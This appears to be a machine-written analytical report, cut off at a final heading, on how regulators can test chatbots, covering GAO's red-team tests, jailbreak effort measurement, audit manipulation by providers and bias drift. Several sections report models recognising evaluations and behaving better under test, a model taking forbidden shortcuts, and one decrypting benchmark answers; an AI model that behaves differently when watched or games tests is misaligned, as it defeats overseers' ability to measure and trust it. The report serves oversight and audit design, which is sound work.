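GAO cautioned that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage. The comparison also quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh, who told reporters that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". Some coverage stressed instead that the safeguards had triggered. A safeguard that delays an attacker has some value, but no one can say how much unless GAO publishes the length of the delay on each platform.

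The results cannot be used to rank the four products, even by someone who knows which letter belongs to which company. All four gave way within the same 12-hour limit, and two of them faced a different task from the other two. If one pair had resisted, the simpler explanation might have been that its task was harder for the testers.

### Was the chatbot any worse than a search engine?

The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. GAO partly concedes this in the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, which acknowledges that the information was not new but says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

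A chatbot that speeds up an attacker's research can be dangerous even if all the information it provides is public, because someone who has to spend weeks on research may lose interest or be noticed. The tests had no control group, so they do not measure how much time the chatbots saved.

A regulator could measure how much a chatbot helps with a harmful task by randomly giving some volunteers a chatbot and others only a search engine, with the same task and deadline. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. If half the chatbot group and a fifth of the search group produced something usable, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more people. The organisers would also need a secure site and probably a harmless substitute task, so the result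 might not apply to the real one.

### Fixed scenarios give rates but little pressure

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN took a different approach in late 2025. They put the same set of scenarios to ten chatbots and collected 720 responses, so an outsider can compare how often each chatbot helped. With 72 responses per chatbot, the margin of error would be up to about 12 percentage points if the responses were independent, but it is probably wider because responses within one scenario tend to go the same way. The test could therefore separate a chatbot that usually helps from one that usually refuses, but not two with similar rates.

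The testers made little effort to overcome a refusal, which limits what a good score can show about resistance to deliberate misuse. Raw Story reported that all four chatbots GAO tested refused to help at first. A test that recorded only those first replies would have given them a perfect score.

I would not conclude from this that fixed scenarios are useless.

Some people who ask a chatbot for help with violence act on impulse and give up after one refusal. A fixed test estimates how the chatbot treats them. GAO's method is better suited to people who keep trying. A regulator worried about both groups needs both tests and should report the results separately.

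### A search with a budget

In an adversarial test, the tester searches for a way through the safeguards. If the tester finds none, the regulator learns only that someone with that skill, time and access failed to find one. The harder the tester looked, the stronger the evidence that the safeguards work.

If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour and needs *T* hours on average to break a service, the chance of not breaking it in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*).

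| Average time needed to break the service | Chance that 12 hours find nothing | Chance that 120 hours find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 12 hours | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 40 hours | 74% | 5% |
| 200 hours | 94% | 55% |

A 12-hour search without success therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that such a tester needs more than four hours on average to succeed. In general, this lower bound is about a third of the time spent, for the same reason that *n* random answers without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

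Even a service that takes one person 40 hours to break offers limited protection against a crowd. If 100 people each try for an hour, independently and with the same skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If someone who succeeds posts the method online, the others may need only minutes. A regulator should therefore measure both how long it takes to find a method and how long a second person needs to reuse it.

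A constant chance per hour is only a rough assumption. Testers' chances rise as they learn, but they also run out of ideas. Once that happens, another 12 hours from the same person may add little, and the money would be better spent on a new tester with a different background.

### Measuring the effort

An earlier GAO briefing on malicious use noted a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that no AI system can be fully secured. If every service can eventually be broken, annual tests are more useful if they measure the time and skill needed to break it, which can rise or fall, and not only whether it broke.

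The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The time needed rose roughly fortyfold, from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

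Luck alone would rarely produce so large a gap. If two services are equally hard to break and the chance of breaking them per hour is constant, the probability that a search on one, chosen beforehand, takes at least *r* times as long as a search on the other is 1/(1 + *r*). That is about 2% for a fortyfold rise but 20% for a fourfold rise, so one search per model can reveal a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. The 2% is too low if the institute picked this pair from many because the gap was striking. The improvement also concerns biological misuse, where providers have made a particular effort, so it doesn't show how the same models handle questions about explosives.

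How long testers take to find a weakness also depends on their access. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and access to its internal safety monitors. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models at several stages of development. A tester who can study a filter from the inside will probably find its weak points sooner than GAO could with ordinary accounts. Seven hours of work with that access may therefore equal far more for an outsider, and finding no weak points with it is stronger evidence of safety.

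Testers also improve from year to year. If they break a new model's safeguards in half the time they needed for the last one, the safeguards may be weaker or the testers may be better. The regulator can distinguish between these explanations by having the same team also attack an older model in each round, as long as the provider keeps that model available. The team should not include anyone who already knows how to break the older model.

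The average time per success must include the hours spent on failed searches. Suppose five teams each get up to 20 hours with a service. Two succeed, after 6 and 14 hours, and three run out of time. The teams have spent 80 hours for two successes, so the estimate is 40 hours per success. Averaging only the two successful teams would give 10 hours and make the service look four times as weak. Even the correct estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 11 to 330 hours, so a regulator that wants to detect small changes needs many more teams.

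### Automated auditors

Software can make it easier to keep the effort constant. An automated auditor is a language model that plays the attacker. It questions the service, adapts to each reply, and stops when it succeeds or reaches a set number of turns. Another model usually grades the conversation. The regulator can run the same auditor against every service at a cost it knows in advance, and people then need to check only the apparent successes and a sample of the rest.

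However, experiments in 2026 found that an automated auditor's results depend on the context the tester gives it. Suppose an auditor gets past a service's safeguards in 3% of conversations when it is told only which harm to test for, and in 12% when it is also told about the service and its rules. A regulator that used the short instructions in spring and the long ones in autumn would report that the failure rate had quadrupled, even though the service had not changed.

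The regulator therefore has to store the auditor's exact version, instructions and background documents along with the results. But an unchanged auditor will fall behind real attackers, so each round needs one run with the stored auditor, to detect changes in the service, and another with the strongest auditor available, to better estimate the present danger. Neither can entirely replace human testers. A thousand conversations may all fail because the auditor never tried a certain approach, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent attempts.

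### What the regulator should record

To measure effort, the regulator should record the hours each tester spent, the testers' experience, the number of accounts and conversations, and any computing costs. Twelve hours of testing could be the work of one beginner or a team of specialists. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so its own 12-hour limit does not show how long a novice would take.

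The record of access should include the model version, the date, the type of account, the country, the tools switched on and any inside information. Public accounts of GAO's tests differ on the month. GAO says only that they took place in spring 2026, while ABC News reported April and Raw Story reported May. The model version matters more than the month, and GAO withheld information about the models. A regulator can keep such details confidential for a while, but it needs them to make a later round of tests comparable with the first.

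The regulator should fix the stopping rule before the test by setting the maximum effort and the result that counts as a success. Otherwise testers can stop after an unsuccessful afternoon if they expect the service to be safe, or continue for a month if they expect it to be unsafe. The record should also include every abandoned attempt.

"Harmful output" can mean anything from a vague encyclopedia paragraph to a complete plan, so the tests need a scale of severity. Experts who don't know which service produced a result could grade it by how specific it is, whether its errors would make it fail, and how much it adds to what a search engine offers. The regulator should also record when each safeguard acted. Suspending an account before the chatbot gives a dangerous answer prevents harm, while suspending it afterwards may still help the police if the provider reports the user. After the test,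 the regulator could ask the provider for a list of accounts flagged during that period and check whether it includes the testers' accounts.

A pass could then read: "Five experienced testers, using ordinary paid accounts, each spent 40 hours on this version in May and obtained nothing that experts judged usable." Under the constant-chance assumption, those 200 hours without a usable result would show that such testers need more than about 67 hours on average to get one. The claim also assumes that the service did not spot the testers and treat them more strictly than other customers.

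## Volkswagen and language models: products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that detected when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming diesel engines to run their full emissions controls only during official tests. Volkswagen admitted fitting the software to 11 million cars worldwide, according to *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024).

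### How the cars passed

Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where each car stood on rollers and followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. This made the results comparable, but it also made it possible for software to recognize a test. During a test, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows the published pattern. Volkswagen's software used signs like these to determine when to run the full emissions controls.

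More laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem, because each would have repeated the conditions that the software recognised. The discovery came from a project that John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped would help to improve European diesel cars. He expected American ones to be fairly clean. Researchers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in the American cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the Volkswagens emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit.

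That gap did not prove cheating, because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration also raise emissions. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not close the gap. It admitted to the software only after regulators made clear they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation.

The EU then changed its own tests. Every member state now has to check cars in real driving, the European Court of Auditors reported in a 2019 briefing, either by testing cars already in use or through market surveillance. A new on-road test measures nitrogen oxides, a new laboratory test is meant to narrow the gap in carbon dioxide, and interested third parties may run emissions tests too. The auditors warned that the checks depend on how well each country carries them out, that manufacturers may find ways around the new tests, and that high costs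 may limit testing by third parties, according to EUbusiness. Transport & Environment's *EU air quality rules are failing says court auditors* made a further complaint, that even new cars that pass the on-road test emit dangerous amounts of pollution. (Transport & Environment is a campaign group.)

Carmakers can get better results in the laboratory than on the road without secret software. Van Overstraeten reported that they exploited loopholes in the test rules in the 2010s, and that the auditors called the resulting gap between laboratory and road emissions of carbon dioxide "enormous". Real carbon dioxide emissions from most cars had not fallen in 12 years.

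A chatbot can behave differently under test for two reasons. The provider may treat the regulator's accounts or prompts differently, as Volkswagen did with laboratory tests. Or the model may infer from the prompt that it is being tested and answer differently, even if nobody at the company intended that.

### When a company treats the regulator differently

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta made its public library of advertisements look cleaner to Japanese regulators. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators used to search for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up. It avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically. This is not evidence that any chatbot provider does something similar, but a provider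 that wanted to would need little more than a list of the regulator's accounts and a stricter filter.

Several researchers have worked out how much an auditor can learn about a company that manipulates the audit. Their proofs mostly concern whether two groups of people get a "yes" equally often in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the company can swap its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's old questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer any other question differently. If the company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because the auditor can't infer one answer from another. If the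 auditor has asked 1,000 out of 100,000 possible questions, the company can still change its answers to the other 99,000.

In experiments with fairly simple models, the more flexible ones were harder to audit. Large language models are even more flexible, so a regulator should not expect clever question design to solve the problem. Godinot and colleagues hoped their results would persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

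*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fakes its answers during the audit itself. The company receives all the questions at once and knows who sent them, which is the worst case for the auditor. The auditor's only defence is to have some idea of what an honest company's answers would look like. This defence always fails if the company has the same knowledge. The auditor must accept that an honest company could also be fair, so at least one set of answers looks both honest and fair, and the company can send that set.

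An auditor can make manipulation easier to detect by privately and independently collecting questions with correct answers. A company that changes many answers to look fair will then get suspiciously many of them wrong. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Raising the number of questions towards 5,000 prevented this in one easy task, detecting smiles, but not in the other three cases. On harder tasks, models make many mistakes even when the company hasn't altered their answers, so the auditor has to tolerate as many mistakes from a company that has.

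This defence works even less well for safety tests. A faked loan decision may be wrong, but a faked refusal to help build a bomb matches the regulator's answer key. According to the theory, an auditor whose reference answers already satisfy the rule perfectly has no chance of detecting the manipulation. Private answers could still expose a crude fake, such as a filter that also refuses harmless questions whenever the regulator asks them.

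A second source of answers is more promising. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who sees only the company's official audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many questions it asks. They therefore compare those answers with a source the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see. In a test on census data, 127 cross-checks among 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation, although the method of matching the two sources was right only 94.2% of the time.

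The auditor has to estimate, without the company's involvement, how much the two sources differ when the company is honest. Otherwise the company could pass off manipulation as ordinary noise, which is common in chatbots, since even two answers from the same website often disagree.

### When the model recognises the test

Researchers can show a model a set of transcripts and ask which come from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the nine leading models tested scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* also found that scores depend on how the question is worded and which model wrote the transcripts, which makes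 results from different studies hard to compare.

It is easier to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put this kind of awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. But a low count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus:

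| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A regulator that only searched the answers for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

A developer can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models, and in all six the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their answers.

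Anthropic's November 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2 examines whether the model's recognition of a test is connected to its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect recognition of the test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

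The post's main criticism is that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the change in those choices. I think this is fair. A model that behaves better because it recognises a test gets too good a score, but a model might also take a risk only because it has worked out that the scenario is fictional.

Chinese models also recognize safety tests. Their recognition rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The research lab Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could do this, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

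### Does recognition change behaviour?

The best evidence that language models behave differently under test comes from experiments that change how strongly a model suspects a test but keep the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these features may also make a model worse at noticing suspicious requests, so recognizing the test may not explain the whole effect.

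*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment, in which a task tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). Fable 5.2 also took far fewer shortcuts than other models across a set of such traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

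OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' decisions in safety tests of agents with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Giving it an incorrect objective moved the rate the other way, and the models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

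These findings can be reconciled because the line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned agents' behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it also hinted at the objective. A model can look safer than it is if it guesses the objective correctly, and less safe if it guesses wrongly. A regulator therefore cannot correct for models recognising a test by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

A test of ability can also become unreliable when the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model in some cases identified the test and decrypted the answers.

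To see how much recognition could weaken a clean result, suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining *n*(1 − *r*) tests say anything about real use, and the usual 95% bound of 3/*n* becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). For 3,000 tests without a failure:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Failure rate in real use below |
|---|---|---|
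| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 45.5% | 1,635 | 0.18% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

At the rate measured for Opus 4.6, the bound nearly doubles, which is a smaller problem than a badly chosen test list. At a rate of 99%, the regulator learns almost nothing from the tests. The calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous prompts as tests no more often than it does other prompts. If blatant requests for harm are the easiest to recognise, the true bound for those requests is higher.

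Different behaviour under test is probably less of a problem when a regulator asks chatbots short, everyday questions than when it tests agents in invented workplaces, because a question about painkillers looks much the same whether a patient or an inspector types it.

### Covert accounts and hidden questions

Testing through ordinary accounts, as GAO did, makes it harder for a provider to single out the regulator. Managing these accounts takes staff time, because the provider can link them through payment details or a burst of similar prompts, and it may suspend an account repeatedly used to request dangerous material.

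The regulator can check whether declared accounts get special treatment by randomly assigning the same prompts to declared and covert accounts on the same product. If the declared accounts get bad answers 1% of the time and the covert ones 5%, about 285 answers from each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% with the same probability would take about 23,500 answers from each group. Neither comparison can show whether the model recognizes test prompts, because both kinds of account use the same wording.

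Regulators sometimes have to announce an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how few answers a company would then need to fake. With 400 questions split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess gap of one percentage point between them. They propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions first. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read selected answers without revealing which ones, so the company would have to fake many more answers to be confident of hiding the gap.

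The auditor also mixes in check questions whose real answers it already has, perhaps from the public product. If the company fakes a share *s* of its answers and cannot identify the *k* check questions, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 20 check questions, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching a company that fakes two of 400 answers, and about an 88% chance if the company fakes 40. A chatbot's honest answers vary, so one mismatch proves little, and the regulator would need to repeat each check question and look for a consistent difference.

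### Realistic prompts and real traffic

If the model itself recognises tests, the regulator has to make the tests look more like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues built their tests from real conversations partly for this reason. A regulator could ask volunteers to donate recent chats, but volunteers may differ from other users, and few people will donate the conversations that matter most for safety.

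Realism is also hard to check. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any measure of how realistic a test seems to a model needs validating against deployment data. Tests of the most dangerous actions have to be partly fake, since nobody should give an agent a real chance to do serious damage. Models are also best at recognising tests when the transcripts are of agents.

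Comparing test answers with logged traffic, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. OpenAI is starting to track the difference between test and deployed behavior directly. An outsider needs the provider's cooperation or a legal right to see the logs, and users' privacy limits what anyone can read. Someone independent should also choose the records, because a provider could select ones that make the difference look small. Even complete logs may contain too few attempts at serious misuse to compare.

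### Penalties

Penalties can make special treatment unprofitable, but only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of detecting it. If a provider saves €10 million by faking its answers and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only when the fine is above €100 million. With a 70% chance of detection, a fine of €14.3 million is enough. Spending on covert testing therefore lowers the fine needed for deterrence by making detection more likely.

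The law would also have to define special treatment narrowly. The offence should be treating a regulator differently because it is the regulator. Providers have good reasons to apply different safeguards to children, new accounts or users in different countries, and an honest provider may suspend a regulator's covert account because its prompts look dangerous.

A fine for deception does not suit a provider whose model has learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The regulator could instead require the provider to measure how differently each new model behaves in tests and in real use, and could refuse to accept a test score as evidence about real use until it has seen that measurement.

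## A bias audit repeated over 13 months: how long a result stays valid

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, and the provider may change it the next day. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same bias audit three times in 13 months to find out how much of a result still held. Providers can change what they deploy in two ways. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes its deployment, for instance with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model offered under a given name.

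Researchers have known about such changes since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June. Facchini recounts that they found large differences in how the same models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that nobody had disclosed when or how the models had changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did not ask what this meant for people already relying on an earlier test.

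### One pitch, many founders

Each of Facchini's prompts told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and asked whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch described an AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. There were six universities, of which Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua were the elite ones and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining the names and universities produced 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, giving 5,400 answers per run.

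Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026. The October round added five other pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

By the second round, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access route Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

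### The advantage lasted, but its size changed

All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured founders from elite universities. The table gives the advantage as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Models | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
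| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, then 3.7 Flash, then 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek: V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral: Large 2411, then Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered elite founders about €17,000 more on an average investment of about €121,000. A year later, the gap was about €13,000, and an earlier advantage for French names over White American ones (*d* = 0.30) had disappeared.

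DeepSeek's bias in favor of elite founders shifted from how much it invested toward whether it invested at all. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts among funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

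Mistral's *d* more than doubled even though its gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. The new model's investments varied much less, so the smaller gap was larger relative to their spread. A regulator comparing rounds should therefore look at the raw difference as well as the standardised one.

### How firm the changes are

The result for GPT-4.1 depends on what counts as one observation. If every answer counts separately, the fall in the elite advantage has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.17. It remains significant after the Holm correction, which applies a stricter threshold because testing nine effects raises the risk of a false positive (corrected *p* = 0.029). If each of the 36 names counts as one observation, the corrected *p* is 0.585, which is no evidence of a change. Counted this way, none of the nine effects changed significantly on its own, including the advantage for French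 names. A joint test of all nine did find a change (*p* = 0.005), so the overall pattern had probably shifted, although it is unclear which effects changed.

An auditor can count answers to check whether the result for these 36 names has changed, but has to count names to generalise to other founders.

Each successor model also differed from its predecessor in the joint test. Across the 36 separate comparisons, only DeepSeek's changes in the elite and female advantages remained significant after correction (both *p* = 0.036). Facchini tested the models in three of the four pairs a year apart, so time may explain some of the difference. The two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, and the difference between their elite advantages was not significant after correction.

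The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. The advantage was significant after correction in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study's main weakness is that it retested each model only once after a short interval, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. Claude's *d* rose by 0.17 in five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's fell in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, so some of the apparent drift may be ordinary instability.

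ChatGPT generated the founders' names, and Facchini did not check whether people associate them with the intended gender and origin. The 2025 answers are not labelled with the model that produced them. Facchini developed the hypotheses about change after seeing the data from the first two rounds. The study covers a single task. Facchini does not claim that favouring elite graduates is unfair, since investors may have economic reasons for it.

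### A lasting bias and expired evidence

Facchini's explanation is that a whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because their makers train them on similar data, while an audit covers one model on one date. The bias can therefore persist after the audit result is out of date. The company that uses the model is responsible for decisions made with it but does not control when the model changes.

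One of Facchini's remedies is to audit successive models as a series. The 16 runs cover ten different models, and all ten favoured elite founders. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for developers' records, ten out of ten gives a 92% chance that an eleventh, similar model will do the same. This record is a good reason to look for the bias in the next model, but a poor guide to its size, since *d* ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

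A series is less useful for clearing a new model. If ten models lacked a certain fault, the chance that the next one lacks it would also be 92%, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it has the fault. A regulator can use a series to decide what to test first, but each new model still needs its own test before anyone calls it safe.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI:

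| Company | Stated notice before withdrawing a standard model | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

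OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model, and the notice periods were in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. One person coded the documents with help from a language model, and no second coder checked the judgements.

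A notice period only has to be long enough for someone to test the successor. Facchini stresses that no notice period covers a full year, but the October round of 194,400 calls took two days, so three months is plenty if the successor is already available.

Changes without warning are a bigger problem. Google recorded in its changelog for 8 October 2026 that it now sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI says in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure, made a few times a year, can alter the same model's output, but it does not date them. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which can matter as much to a safety test as a new model.

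### New York City's one-year rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets the best-known legal limit on the age of an AI audit. It forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

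DeepSeek's results show how much such a ratio can change in a year, although elite education is not one of the law's categories. V3.1 funded about 62% of founders with an elite education and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. V4 Pro funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so only V3.1 would have passed. An employer whose supplier had switched models the day after the audit could have relied on the 0.89 ratio for almost a year.

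The published summary would not reveal the switch. The employer has to give the audit date and a "distribution date", but the City of New York defines the distribution date as the day the employer began using the tool, and a new model inside the same product need not change it. The audit normally uses records of past candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law sets no specific requirement for the period those records cover. If half of them came from each DeepSeek model, the ratio would be about 0.74, which would not be accurate for either model.

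DCWP also explains that the law requires no particular action when an audit finds a disparity, although anti-discrimination law may. The employer is responsible for the audit, not the company that built the tool, and the employer may learn late that the model has changed.

Even this simple rule has proved hard to enforce. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

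Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits or when the audits had taken place. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to monitor the annual audits but declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints. WilmerHale has since told clients, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

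### Fixed intervals or a retest after each change

How well a fixed interval works depends on how often the model changes. If changes come at random, on average every *τ* months, and the regulator tests every *T* months, the latest test describes the current model for a share (*τ*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*)) of the time:

| Average time between changes | Yearly test | Quarterly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|---|
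| 12 months | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| 6 months | 43% | 79% | 92% |
| 2 months | 17% | 52% | 79% |

A change every two months is realistic. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months.

Facchini would instead require a retest whenever the model changes. If it changes every two months, that means about six tests a year, half as many as monthly testing, and the evidence is out of date only during each retest. This is clearly the better rule if the regulator learns of every change. It also requires more work from an agency than an annual deadline does, and New York's agency did not routinely track the annual deadlines.

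Someone also has to decide which changes to a system require a response. The same question arises under EU law, where the trigger for high-risk systems is "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable shift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require disclosure. They offer their thresholds only as examples and warn that a provider could keep the model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other behavior drifts.

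Facchini's third proposal, a version record in every response, would have exposed Google's redirect. To be useful, the record would have to identify the filters, system prompt and settings as well as the model's name. From September 2026, Facchini logged the name of the model that served each answer, and it always matched the one requested, even when Claude's results changed within five weeks.

An outsider would still have to take the provider's word for it. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered a way to check that the model answering a request was the one in its safety report, although seven published numerical safety results. The hosting company Replicate, however, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later confirm that nothing in it has changed.

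### How an outsider can detect a silent change

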